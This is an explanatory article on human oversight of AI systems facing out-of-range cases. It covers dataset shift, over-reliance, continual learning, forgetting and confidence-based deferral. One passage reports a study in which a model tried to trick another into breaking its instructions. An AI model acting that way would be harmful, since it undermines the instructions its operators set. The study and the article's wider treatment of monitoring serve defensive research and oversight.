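# Human oversight and error detection when AI is used outside the range of its training

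## Training range, oversight and the kinds of error

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the assigned work of monitoring an AI system and intervening to reduce the risk of harm. Examples include a radiologist checking a scan that software has marked as clear and a recruiter rereading applications that a screening tool rejected. Organisations rely on oversight because AI systems make mistakes that nobody can list in advance. Oversight is harder when a system is given a case unlike any in its training data. The output is then more likely to be wrong, but it may look no different from a correct one, and the person checking it may have little information to judge it by.

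### What a model's training range is

Most current AI systems are machine-learning models, programs that learn patterns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Suppose an accounts department uses one to assign supplier invoices to cost accounts. Its developers gave it five years of typed invoices from domestic suppliers, each labelled with the account a bookkeeper chose, and adjusted the model until its choices matched. Those invoices set the model's training range, the kinds of cases its training data represent (technically, its training distribution). Next month's electricity bill falls within the range, even though the model has never processed that exact bill. A photograph of a handwritten receipt from a contractor abroad is an out-of-range case (technically, an out-of-distribution example).

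A model's reported accuracy usually describes only cases within its training range. Developers commonly split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other, so the test cases resemble the training cases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, call this a best-case scenario for the AI.

An AI's accuracy can drop steeply outside the range of its training. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point*, a review of skin-lesion imaging, describes a 2019 competition in which the best algorithm's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the diagnoses) fell from 82.0% on familiar kinds of images to 58.8% on a set closer to the variety seen in real clinics. Not every model loses that much. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a systematic review of 86 radiology algorithms, in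 which 81% lost accuracy on outside data but only about a quarter lost 0.1 or more in area under the curve, a score on which 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. An out-of-range case is therefore a reason to suspect an error, but not proof of one.

### How a case falls outside the range

Dataset shift is a mismatch between the data developers used to build a model and the data it receives in use. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021), in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*, call it a major driver of AI malfunction in medicine. Formally, if *x* is the input (the invoice) and *y* is the correct answer (the account), the training data follow some joint distribution p(x, y), and a shift has occurred when the cases in use follow a different one. Since p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y|x), the change can be in the inputs, p(x), in the relation between an input and its correct answer,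 p(y|x), or in both.

**New inputs.** Covariate shift occurs when the distribution of inputs, p(x), changes but the probability of each label given an input, p(y|x), does not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of a program that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to sort cartoons. The labels still apply, but the pictures look nothing like the training data. In practice, the change is often in something no expert would think relevant. The *Supplement to “The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence”*, by Finlayson and colleagues, describes a hip-fracture model that relied on the make of X-ray scanner and the date of the order. Its performance dropped significantly when researchers compared patients who matched on those details. Another team tested a commercial melanoma detector on the same skin lesions before and after a surgeon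 had marked them with a pen, and its specificity (the share of harmless lesions it correctly cleared) differed by up to 40%.

In **concept shift**, the relation between input and answer, p(y|x), changes. In the accounts office, this happens when the finance director redraws the list of cost accounts. The electricity bill looks the same as it did last month, but the old answer is now wrong. In medicine, doctors measure the protein troponin when they suspect a heart attack. Finlayson and colleagues note that older tests came back positive almost exclusively in heart attacks, while newer, more sensitive ones come back positive in a variety of conditions. The same entry in a patient's record therefore now means something different. The pandemic similarly changed the link between fever and bacterial sepsis, and one American hospital switched off its sepsis alert as a result.

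Changes in record-keeping can have the same effect even when the patients don't change. Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts*, took the records of more than 40,000 patients at one hospital from 2008 to 2019, trained models on each year's data to predict death in hospital, and tested every model on every year. The years fell into two clusters, before and after the hospital moved from the ninth to the tenth edition of the international diagnosis codes, and models trained on one cluster performed worse on the other. This happened even though the researchers had grouped the codes of both editions into common chapters. The result is only an association, and anonymisation blurs the admission dates by up to a year, but the change of edition is at least a plausible cause.

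*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) ranks concept shift as the hardest type of dataset shift for any learning system, because no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation it has learned. A warning device that looks for unfamiliar inputs will also miss concept shift if the input distribution, p(x), has not changed.

A change in how common each answer is (prior probability shift) can also change p(y|x), through Bayes' theorem. Suppose a certain shadow appears on 80% of chest X-rays from patients with pneumonia and on 10% of the rest. In a hospital where 20% of patients have pneumonia, 240 of every 1,000 X-rays will show the shadow, and 160 of those will be from patients with pneumonia, or two in three. In a hospital where only 2% have it, 114 will show the shadow and 16 of those will be from patients with pneumonia, or about one in seven. A model that learned the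 odds in the first hospital will therefore raise far too many false alarms in the second, even though X-rays of patients with pneumonia look the same in both hospitals, as do X-rays of patients without it.

An AI system may be given a task it was not trained for, as when someone asks the invoice model whether a supplier is committing fraud, or a patient has a disease that was never on a diagnostic model's list. A classifier with a fixed list of answers will normally pick one of them even when none is correct. In the 2019 skin-lesion competition, the algorithms had particular difficulty with diagnoses absent from their training. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* warns that such a system may give a confident answer when it would be safer to pass the case to a person.

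### Why the boundary blurs for large language models

With the invoice model, a bookkeeper could in principle look through the training data. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from such a broad mixture of text that this kind of inspection is no longer meaningful. According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, broad training covers more cases but can also make a model look robust only because the test resembles something in the training data. The model may still fail when the goal, the form of the interaction or a hidden assumption changes. For example, a model trained on a million contracts may still be outside its range when a firm connects it to a filing system and asks it to act on a contract.

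Researchers who need a clear boundary have had to build one. For *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026), they planned to train a small model from scratch on machine-written children's stories, which should contain no spelling mistakes, and used typing errors as the out-of-range input. This setup is very different from an office chatbot. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) study models that handle images and text together. They call the boundary "ill-defined" because the concepts in such data are open-ended and blend into one another, so they ask instead how thoroughly training is likely to have covered something. They count a common object as out of range if it appears in a scene it has little to do with, or in a distorted or unusual form. Ten leading models did notably worse on about 40,000 yes-or-no items of this sort, even though the categories were ordinary. These results suggest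 that a case can be out of range even when its subject is familiar.

Company secrecy adds to the difficulty. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 AI companies on 100 indicators of openness. The average score fell from 58 to 40 in a year. Training data was among the topics companies disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported scores on.

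The EU's AI Act now requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and regulators have been able to enforce this requirement since 2 August 2026. In January 2026, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz could find only five summaries, none from a major provider (*Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, 2026). The accompanying tracker, the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, now lists 80, though it reports vague and incomplete information in them.

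Even a well-completed summary would not help a reviewer much. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers must give the amount of data only within broad ranges and name the top 10% of the internet domains they scraped. That may help a publisher assert copyright, but an insurance clerk cannot tell from it whether the model was trained on claims like the one under review. Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, adds that such rules do not reveal the practices and rationales that shape these systems.

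### The worker's own training

The person checking the output also has limits, which may differ from the model's. An experienced bookkeeper can read a handwritten foreign receipt that the invoice model can't process, while a new trainee may be unable to judge an ordinary lease payment that the model sorts correctly. In discussions of oversight, "outside training" is therefore ambiguous unless it is clear whether the phrase refers to the model's training or the checker's.

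A case may fall inside or outside the model's training range, and the worker may or may not be competent to judge it, which gives four situations. In each, the share of cases with an uncaught error is the model's error rate multiplied by the share of errors the worker misses. The percentages below are based on invented figures, which assume that the model errs on 5% of in-range cases and 40% of out-of-range cases, that a competent worker misses one error in five, and that a worker who is not competent misses four in five.

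| | Worker competent on the case | Case outside the worker's training |
|---|---|---|
| **In the model's range** | Few errors, and the worker catches most of them: 1% get through | Few errors, but the worker depends on the model: 4% get through |
| **Outside the model's range** | Many errors, which the worker has the knowledge to catch: 8% get through | Many errors and little ability to catch them: 32% get through |

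The most dangerous case is a task outside both the model's training range and the worker's expertise, because the model is more likely to be wrong and the worker is less likely to notice. Finlayson and colleagues advise clinicians to watch for misalignment between a model's predictions and their own clinical judgment. This is sound advice for people who can form their own judgment, but a worker who can't will not notice any misalignment and may have no answer other than the model's.

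Such cases are more common than they would be if the two kinds of limit were independent, because a new disease or laboratory test is new to everybody. The troponin example belongs here, since Finlayson and colleagues draw it from a paper about the trouble that human clinicians had in adapting to the new tests. Liu and colleagues reasonably suggest that people may be better at spotting a model's mistakes on out-of-range cases because human judgment copes better with change. Their suggestion applies to cases in the lower left of the table, but much less to those in the lower right.

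Overseers also need to know where the model's training range ends. An expert cardiologist may not know which patients the software was trained on. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* raises this concern about clinicians in general, noting that employers seldom require or test the ability to evaluate a model independently.

### What oversight is meant to achieve

In 2025 researchers from computer science, psychology, law and philosophy met at Dagstuhl, a German centre for computer science, to work out what human oversight should mean. The resulting paper, *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), defines it as a deliberate human activity whose goal is "sufficiently mitigating risks in the use of an AI system" for a specific task. One or more people monitor how the system operates and what it produces, and intervene when professional judgment,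 established criteria or the law indicates that they should. Under this definition, oversight succeeds if harms become less likely and less severe.

On this account, "deliberate" oversight requires an organisation to designate people for the role, train them and give them a place in its structure, often with the work spread over several people. This excludes much of what is called oversight, including cases where an employee merely happens to see the outputs.

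Gaube and colleagues then set out three aims, each more demanding than the last. *Handover* means that a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. The person must understand the situation well enough to do so safely. If a case is outside both the model's range and the worker's training, handover passes the problem to someone who cannot solve it either.

*Error detection* requires more of the overseer, because the system has produced an answer instead of stopping. The overseer must notice that the answer is inadequate and decide whether to override it (replace it with their own decision). Whether this works depends on how detectable the errors are, how capable the overseer is and whether the available interventions are effective.

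*Synergy* means that the person and the system together do better than either would alone. To achieve it, the person must correct enough of the wrong outputs and leave enough of the right ones alone. Oversight therefore has to limit the damage done by human intervention as well as by the AI.

### Agreement, reliance and automation bias

Assessing synergy requires counting both kinds of human mistake. Liu and colleagues use a four-cell table that compares what the reviewer did with whether the AI was right. They call the two kinds of mistake "overtrust" and "undertrust". "Reliance" is a better word than "trust" here, since the table records what people do, not how they feel about the AI.

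| | AI output correct | AI output wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer accepts it** | Appropriate agreement | Over-reliance |
| **Reviewer rejects it** | Under-reliance | Appropriate disagreement |

Over-reliance is accepting an output that is wrong, and under-reliance is rejecting one that is right. Suppose an AI gets 80 of 100 yes-or-no decisions right, and a reviewer rejects 8 of those 80 and 12 of the 20 wrong ones. Together they get 72 + 12 = 84 decisions right, four more than the AI alone. The gain is the number of wrong outputs rejected minus the number of right outputs rejected, here 12 − 8. A reviewer who rejects as many right outputs as wrong ones therefore doesn't increase the number of correct decisions.

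A human-AI team achieves complementary performance when it scores higher than either member would alone. The team's score of 84 is higher than the AI's, so it qualifies if the reviewer would have scored 75 unaided. If the reviewer would have scored 90, working with the AI lowered the score. Liu and colleagues report that in earlier studies of difficult prediction tasks, human-AI teams seldom beat the AI alone.

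Outside the training range, a human reviewer can add more correct decisions and still let more errors through. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50 out of 100 and the reviewer still accepts 90% of right outputs and 40% of wrong ones, the team gets 75 right. The reviewer now adds 25 correct decisions instead of four, but over-reliance rises from 8 wrong outputs accepted to 20.

Real work differs from this arithmetic in two ways. When there are more than two possible answers, a reviewer can rightly reject the AI's answer and then choose another wrong one. The reviewer also doesn't know which column a case belongs to when deciding it. For example, nobody can know whether a defendant will reoffend at the time of the prediction.

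Over-reliance is an outcome, and one of its causes is automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice instead of looking for evidence oneself. A bookkeeper who could have spotted the wrong account but accepts it without looking at the invoice shows automation bias. A trainee who studies the invoice carefully but lacks the knowledge to see the error also over-relies on the AI, but not because of automation bias. The trainee needs a more expert colleague, because more vigilance will not make up for the missing knowledge.

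The standard medical example is software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms. Finlayson and colleagues recount that clinicians appeared to do better with it in preliminary studies, but some later analyses found that they did worse. Finlayson and colleagues list this as a separate form of dataset shift, which the AI system causes by changing how people work. A hospital that measured its radiologists' performance before the software arrived cannot assume that they still read images in the same way.

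## How far deployed models can adapt

A deployed model sometimes handles an out-of-range case correctly because what it learned in training happens to carry over. Otherwise, someone has to give it new information or train it further. It is easy to confuse cases the model can already handle with cases that need one of these changes. For example, a chatbot that can solve a famous open problem may still sort invoices by last year's account list because nobody has given it the new one.

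A model generalises without any change to its weights, the numbers that developers adjust during training and that determine its output for any given input. It can learn after release only if its weights or the information it receives change.

### Generalising with fixed weights

A model with fixed weights can produce results that are not in any training set. In December 2026, an internal version of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem, which mathematicians had worked on for decades, asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. Claude found a counterexample, so the answer is no. In November, Claude had also proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers more than 160 years old. According to Novaknown's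 *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026), the formal proof is 17.4 million lines long.

The proofs gave new answers to a familiar type of task, since language models train on a great deal of mathematics. They are strong evidence that a model can solve new problems in a field its training covers well, but much weaker evidence that it can handle inputs its training covers poorly, such as a photograph of a crumpled receipt.

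Models of the same generation still fail on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 such questions, for example how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four that posed the same task with different names, wording or layout. The researchers ran each question six times and estimated how often a model would get 16 answers in a row right, four on each question in a family. Under this severe standard, a model that answers a question correctly five times out of six has only a one-in-three chance of passing on that question, because only 5 of the 15 ways to draw four of the six answers avoid the wrong one.

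The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% on the stricter measure. The researchers kept only questions that at least one older model got wrong, so these figures do not estimate error rates in ordinary work. Individual human raters, who each attempted one question per family, got 90.8% right.

People and models tended to fail on different things, which is encouraging for oversight. Counting objects and reading text in images were among the tasks where models were least accurate, though people found them very easy. People did worst on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from errors of visual perception. Another 8% came from answering the familiar version of a question or accepting a false premise, as when a model gave the textbook answer to a riddle whose key condition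 the researchers had changed. These errors resemble the troponin example, where a familiar-looking input now calls for a different answer.

Asking the strongest model the same question again is a poor way to catch such errors. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra got at least one of four attempts right on 97.9% of questions and all four right on 97.5%, so nearly all its mistakes were on questions it got wrong all four times. The smaller GPT-6 Luna was much less consistent, with corresponding figures of 85.4% and 60.9%, so repeating questions would expose more of its errors.

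*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on office tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The two leading models averaged 65% on the group's grading scheme. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which none of six models met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. GPT-6.2 Astra, the most consistent model in Kelly and colleagues' test, scored 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, which had been much less consistent on the easy questions. The tasks come from one organisation, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a model that is reliable in one kind of work will be reliable in another.

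### Why checkable answers matter

Part of the contrast between the proofs and the office tasks comes from how people check the answers. The proof assistant Lean is a program that accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from fixed rules. Failed attempts do little harm because Lean rejects them. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5% and k = 100, that is 99.4%. A clerk who has no checker and takes the first answer gets a wrong one 95% of the time. Developers can also train a model on the checker's verdicts, which are easy to get and accurately show which attempts to reinforce.

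Kelly and colleagues' results fit this explanation. The best five models produced at least one correct answer in every family of questions, so a filter that always picked the correct answer would have made them look faultless. In ordinary use, the worker has to do that filtering. A count of mugs is easy to check by eye, but a research plan has no single correct answer, and Epoch had to grade the work by hand. Hong and colleagues point out that AI benchmarks often cover only tasks that are easy to grade. High scores are therefore most common on tasks where errors are easiest to catch.

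Lean verifies that a proof establishes the formal statement in the file, but a person must still confirm that this is the intended statement. Novaknown reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files released by OpenAI in October did not state the theorem that the accompanying paper claimed. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) rebuilt the proof, ran it through three checkers, and traced the definitions to confirm that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces. This mattered because mathematicians already had counterexamples for Banach spaces, a broader class.

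### Four ways to change a released system

When fixed weights are not enough, an organisation has four main options.

| Route | What changes | What persists |
|---|---|---|
| Context and retrieval | The text sent with a request | The document collection, but nothing in the model |
| Stored memory or playbook | Notes kept outside the model | The notes, until someone edits or deletes them |
| Weight update | Some or all of the weights | The new behaviour, in every later case |
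| Scheduled retraining | The whole model version | The new version, until the next release |

A deployed language model can use new information in its input without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. For example, if a finance director splits the "utilities" account in two, a bookkeeper can paste the new account list into a request, and the list can change which account the model picks. The model doesn't keep the list after the session ends, because its weights are unchanged. Retrieval automates the pasting by using a search program to compare the request with a collection of documents and add relevant passages to the request. An administrator can then update the answers by replacing a document, and undo the change by putting the old one back.

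This works best for a concept shift when someone has written down the new rule. It helps little with handwriting the model cannot read, and it fails if the search program selects last year's list. It also works less well when a model must learn several new skills in succession. Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Need Sleep*, gave models material on Manchu and Kalamang, two languages absent from their training, and asked for translations into English. When the models received both languages in sequence, most of the improvement from in-context learning on each language alone disappeared.

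A deployed model can adapt through stored memory, where a program saves notes from one session and adds them to later requests. ACE, one such method, keeps a playbook, which is a text file of advice. After a batch of work, the model proposes lines to add, keep or drop, and the program puts the file in front of every new request. A supervisor can read the file and delete a bad line, which is not possible with a model's weights. But one wrong line, such as "treat all foreign receipts as travel", can affect every case until someone notices it.

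Developers usually update a model's weights by fine-tuning. They collect examples with correct answers, measure the model's error on them, shift the weights slightly to reduce it, and repeat. The model then shows the new behaviour without a reminder in the request. The danger is catastrophic forgetting, which *Beyond Static Models* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) defines as a sharp decline in performance on earlier tasks when a model trains on new ones.

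Forgetting happens because old and new skills share the same weights. Let N(w) be the error on the new task and O(w) the error on the old one, for weights w. A training step with a small step size η changes the weights to w′ = w − η∇N(w). To a first approximation, the old error becomes O(w) − η∇O(w)·∇N(w). If the two gradients conflict, their dot product is negative and the old error rises. Ordinary fine-tuning doesn't prevent this because it measures only the new error.

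Further training can drastically change a model's behavior. In *TFGN*, Ganguli (2026) trained a language model with eight billion parameters on prose and then on Python code. When given the opening words of a sentence about the history of artificial intelligence, the model continued with Python. Ganguli proposes a remedy but withholds its mechanism, so the example is more useful than the remedy.

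Chen and colleagues sort the published remedies for forgetting into three types. Rehearsal mixes old examples into the new training, which requires keeping old data that may be private. Regularisation penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Architectural methods freeze the old weights and add new ones, so the model grows and training on one task is less likely to improve performance on another.

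Weight updates can work well when a program can score each result. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) updated a small model, Qwen3-8B, during use while another model tried to trick it into breaking its instructions. The model followed its instructions in 27.2% of cases without adaptation, 24.1% with examples from earlier attacks added to its context, and 75.2% with the best method of updating weights, which also had about half as much forgetting. The system was a prototype tested on 100 scenarios, and a program judged every response.

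Most workplaces have no such program. If the accounts office assumes that every output its bookkeeper accepted is correct and trains the model on them all, the model also learns the errors that the bookkeeper accepted by relying on it too much. When nobody can judge the output in a case outside the training range, the model has no reliable feedback to learn from.

In **scheduled retraining**, developers gather recent data, combine it with older data, train a new version of the model, then test and release it. A firm may be able to do this monthly for a small invoice classifier. For large language models, Chen and colleagues consider full retraining too expensive for frequent updates. Between releases, the model gets more out of date unless someone supplies recent information another way.

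### Measuring learning and forgetting

An update can raise a model's average accuracy and still make it worse at work it used to do well. Researchers record this in a forgetting matrix. They train the model in K stages and, after each stage, test it on the cases from every stage. The entry R(i, j) is the model's accuracy on the cases from stage j after training on stage i, and row 0 gives its accuracy before any update.

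Suppose the accounts office trains its model first on typed invoices, then on handwritten receipts and then on contracts. The figures here are invented.

| Accuracy | Typed invoices | Handwritten receipts | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before any update** | 40% | 30% | 20% |
| **After typed invoices** | 90% | 35% | 30% |
| **After handwritten receipts** | 70% | 85% | 40% |
| **After contracts** | 60% | 75% | 80% |

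Backward transfer measures how later training affected earlier skills. It is the average of R(K, k) − R(k, k) over every stage k except the last. Here it is [(60 − 90) + (75 − 85)] / 2 = −20 percentage points, where the negative sign indicates forgetting.

Forward transfer measures whether earlier training helped with cases still to come. It is the average of R(k − 1, k) − R(0, k) over every stage except the first. Here, it is [(35 − 30) + (40 − 20)] / 2 = 12.5 points.

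Average accuracy over the three kinds of document rose from 30% to about 72%, but the error rate on typed invoices rose from 10% to 40%. A summary that gave only the average would not show this increase. A bookkeeper who learned after the first stage that the model rarely errs on typed invoices would have no reason to expect more errors, because the invoices haven't changed.

### A comparison of eight methods

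In July 2026, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and elsewhere used this matrix to compare methods that others had mostly tested separately. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) covers eight methods on Qwen3-8B. Two changed only the model's instructions, four changed its weights, and the other two compressed documents or made temporary adjustments.

The first test was a sequence of three unrelated tasks, with 500 training examples each: using software tools, answering questions about company finances and answering biology questions. The second used copies of Wikipedia from 20 November 2025 and the first days of December, January and February. For each interval between copies, the researchers trained the model on 500 facts that had changed, then tested it on other changed facts and on facts that had stayed the same. In the third test, the model read companies'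 annual reports from 2015 to 2020, year by year, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise or fall over the following 30 days.

| Method | How it updates | Three tasks | Wikipedia facts | Annual reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **GEPA** | Rewrites the instructions | Gained almost 40% on finance, then lost nearly all of it | Best on changed facts, but worse on unchanged ones | Got worse on future years |
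| **ACE** | Edits a playbook | Gained, then lost at the same point | Same pattern, but weaker | Fitted past years, failed on future ones |
| **SFT** | Trains on correct answers | Ended below its starting score on at least one task | No gain and no damage on cleaned data | Near chance |
| **SDFT** | Trains while staying close to its previous version | Ended at or above its starting score on all three | Unchanged facts fell from about 0.30 to 0.15 | Reached about 62% on future years |
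| **GRPO** | Reinforces the better answers in a group | Ended below its starting score on at least one task | Learned some changes with little damage | Got worse on past and future years |
| **SDPO** | Trains on pairs of its own better and worse answers | Kept gains on finance and biology | Damaged unchanged facts, but less than SDFT | Held up on future years |
| **Cartridges** | Compresses documents into an add-on | Flat or falling | Close to the untrained model | Steady at 55–58% |
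| **In-place TTT** | Adjusts weights for one input, then resets them | Flat or falling | Close to the untrained model | About 47% on average |

No method did well at everything. Staying close to the previous version helped SDFT keep old skills, but this is a handicap when the old answer needs to change. GRPO adapted better to new facts, where it received a clear right-or-wrong signal, but did badly on share prices, where the signal was mostly noise. An organisation therefore needs to know which kind of shift it faces before choosing a method.

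The Wikipedia result is weaker than it first appears, because many edits in the original data changed format rather than facts. When the researchers removed these edits and gave partial credit for nearly correct answers, SDFT and SDPO no longer damaged unchanged facts. Most methods still failed to learn the changed facts, scoring about the same on them as the untrained model. SDPO and GRPO reached about 0.22 in the last interval, against 0.17 for the untrained model. On the original data, GEPA's best score on changed facts was only 0.24.

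The results of the other two tests also warrant some caution. In the three-task chain, an answer in the wrong format scored zero, so part of the apparent forgetting may be a loss of formatting rather than knowledge. In the annual-report test, the last "future" set contains only 50 filings, all from 2020. A score of 62% on that set means 31 correct answers, and coin flips would score at least that high about 6% of the time.

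The researchers also tested chains of actions in a copy of Gmail, where each step depended on the result of the previous one, such as creating a label, renaming it and applying it to an email. A playbook raised a larger Qwen model's success rate on three-step chains from 32.4% to 46.5%. Qwen3-8B completed no three-step chains before it was trained on a stronger model's successful examples, and 40% afterwards. Its success rate fell to 20% on five-step chains and 6.7% on ten-step chains. A person who checks only the first few steps of an agent's work would therefore miss many of its errors.

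The results come from one small model without extended reasoning, except in the Gmail test, which used a larger model. The researchers caution against reading the results as a ranking. The difference between learning a new skill and replacing an old fact probably matters more than the exact scores.

### Google's sleep framework

In October 2026 Google announced a method that tries to combine context with weight updates. Behrouz and colleagues divide a model's time into "wake" periods, when it receives new input, and "sleep" periods, when it processes that input. The terms are analogies with human memory, and the procedure consists of training steps.

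The first phase is consolidation. The model has groups of weights that update at different speeds, and the fast groups hold recent information. Before overwriting these, the system computes their new values without applying them. It then adds a small set of weights to a slower group and trains only those, so that the enlarged model reproduces the outputs of the model before the update. Finally, it applies the new values and clears the temporary weights from the fast group. Because the older weights in the slow group stay frozen, the new material is less likely to overwrite them.

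In the second phase, called "dreaming", the model writes its own training texts about recent material. The system fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each selected text and rewards the text if that copy then does better on a test task. The process requires a task that can be scored, but no human-written examples.

In one experiment the model had to answer questions about passages without seeing them again. With a single new passage, accuracy rose from 31.9% to 48.9%, but only to 35.7% without dreaming. With 200 passages, accuracy was 46.2%, three points better than an earlier method called SEAL. In both cases the model still got more than half the questions wrong about material it had just learned. An insurer could not rely on it to learn a new claims policy, though the results may be progress in research.

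The method also nearly restored performance on Manchu and Kalamang to the level the model reached when it learned each language alone. On abstract puzzles it succeeded 80% of the time, against 72.5% for SEAL, but there were only eight test puzzles, and the researchers had excluded those that standard methods could not solve. The models in these experiments had between about one and eight billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial models have. None of the experiments followed a model through months of real use, when some of its input would be mistaken or malicious.

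### What deployed products do now

Leading language models do not normally update their weights when a user corrects them. Google Research's announcement *The sleep framework* describes current models as "largely static" once deployed, with no new knowledge after a fixed date. Ganguli makes the same point about every leading model. Products such as ChatGPT can save notes about a user and search the web, but these features change the text the model receives rather than its weights. A reviewer who corrects a chatbot may therefore see the same mistake the next day, or a colleague may see it in another session, unless someone has saved the correction where the system will use it.

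A deployed system can change even when its model's weights are fixed. OpenAI promotes GPT-6 Astra for work such as updating customer records and installing software. If the model enters a wrong address, the error stays in the company's records and may be part of the model's input next time.

The provider may also replace the model. During Kelly and colleagues' study, Google retired Gemini 3.5 Flash and redirected requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. New versions can behave quite differently. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7% on the strict measure of consistency, and its successor scored 73.7%. Even when the new version is better, a reviewer's experience of where the old one failed may mislead them. An organisation should repeat its own tests after such a change, including on cases the old version handled well.

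### Approving updates in advance

Medical regulators have to allow useful updates without letting manufacturers change devices unchecked. In the United States, a significant change to a medical device can require a new application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). A predetermined change control plan lets the manufacturer submit certain future changes for approval together with the original device. Congress authorized these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance for AI-enabled devices two years later.

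The plan described in the guidance has three parts. A description of modifications lists the specific changes the manufacturer intends to make. A modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update, and what performance the new version must reach. An impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change and of all the changes together. If the manufacturer follows the approved plan, it can release the listed changes without another application.

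For example, the manufacturer of a pneumonia detector might plan to add images from a new brand of X-ray scanner to the training data. The protocol could require a minimum accuracy on the new scanner and no meaningful loss of accuracy on the old ones. The second condition tests for forgetting. Without it, a hospital that kept its old scanner could receive an update that works less well on that scanner. If the retrained model misses either target, the manufacturer does not release it.

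The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. If the provider specified a change in advance and documented it in the initial conformity assessment, the change does not count as a substantial modification, which would require a new assessment.

These plans cover only the changes a manufacturer can foresee, such as a new scanner. A pandemic that changes what a fever indicates is harder to foresee. Until the manufacturer has an approved update, the hospital must either keep using the old model with closer human checking or switch it off, as the American hospital did with its sepsis alert.

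## How systems flag unfamiliar cases and hand them to people

An organisation waiting for an update can have the old model answer most cases and withhold its answer on doubtful ones, which go to a person, instead of trusting the model everywhere or switching it off. This is called deferral or selective prediction. It requires a signal, which is a number the system can compute for each case before anyone knows the right answer, and a threshold that determines which cases go to a person.

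Engineers mostly use four signals to flag unfamiliar cases: the model's confidence in its output, the distance between the case and the training data, the disagreement among repeated answers, and the size of a conformal prediction set. Any of them can miss an out-of-range case.

### Output confidence

A classifier such as the invoice model computes a raw score z_k for every account k and turns the scores into probabilities with the formula p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j). Its confidence is the highest of these probabilities. A language model computes similar probabilities for the next fragment of text, and a user can also ask it to state its confidence as a percentage.

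Confidence is a good signal only if it is calibrated, so that about 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are right. To measure this, researchers sort outputs into bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc(m) − conf(m)|

Here n_m is the number of outputs in bin m, n is the total number of outputs, acc(m) is the share of outputs in the bin that are right, and conf(m) is their average confidence. Suppose 600 outputs have an average confidence of 95% and are right 90% of the time, while the other 400 have an average confidence of 70% and are right 50% of the time. The error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points.

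Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested 11 language models from 2024 and 2025. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time. The gap was widest on hard questions. In one task, the models guessed the age at which a person would die and stated how likely the guess was to be within a given number of years. For guesses within one year, they stated 34.2% on average, but the true chance, based on American life tables, was 9.6%. For guesses within 20 years, they were underconfident, at 80.5% against a true 92.0%. Confidence fell as the task got harder, but much less than accuracy did. This is a problem for systems that use stated confidence to decide which cases to hand to a person, because the hard cases are the ones a person most needs to see.

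Models that reason step by step before answering did much better on this task. Their stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with their true chance of being right, compared with 0.48 for other models. Newer models may do even better, but the task contained an obvious cue to its difficulty, which a handwritten receipt may lack.

Part of the overconfidence comes from the chat format. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that six models assigned up to 26% higher confidence to their own answers than to identical answers from a user. Presenting a model's answer as the user's when asking the model for its confidence reduced the problem without retraining.

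Engineers usually recalibrate a classifier with temperature scaling, which *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists among the standard methods for recalibrating a finished model. They divide every raw score by a constant T, the temperature, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of cases with known answers. If two accounts have raw scores of 3 and 0, setting T = 2 lowers the model's confidence in the first from 95% to 82%.

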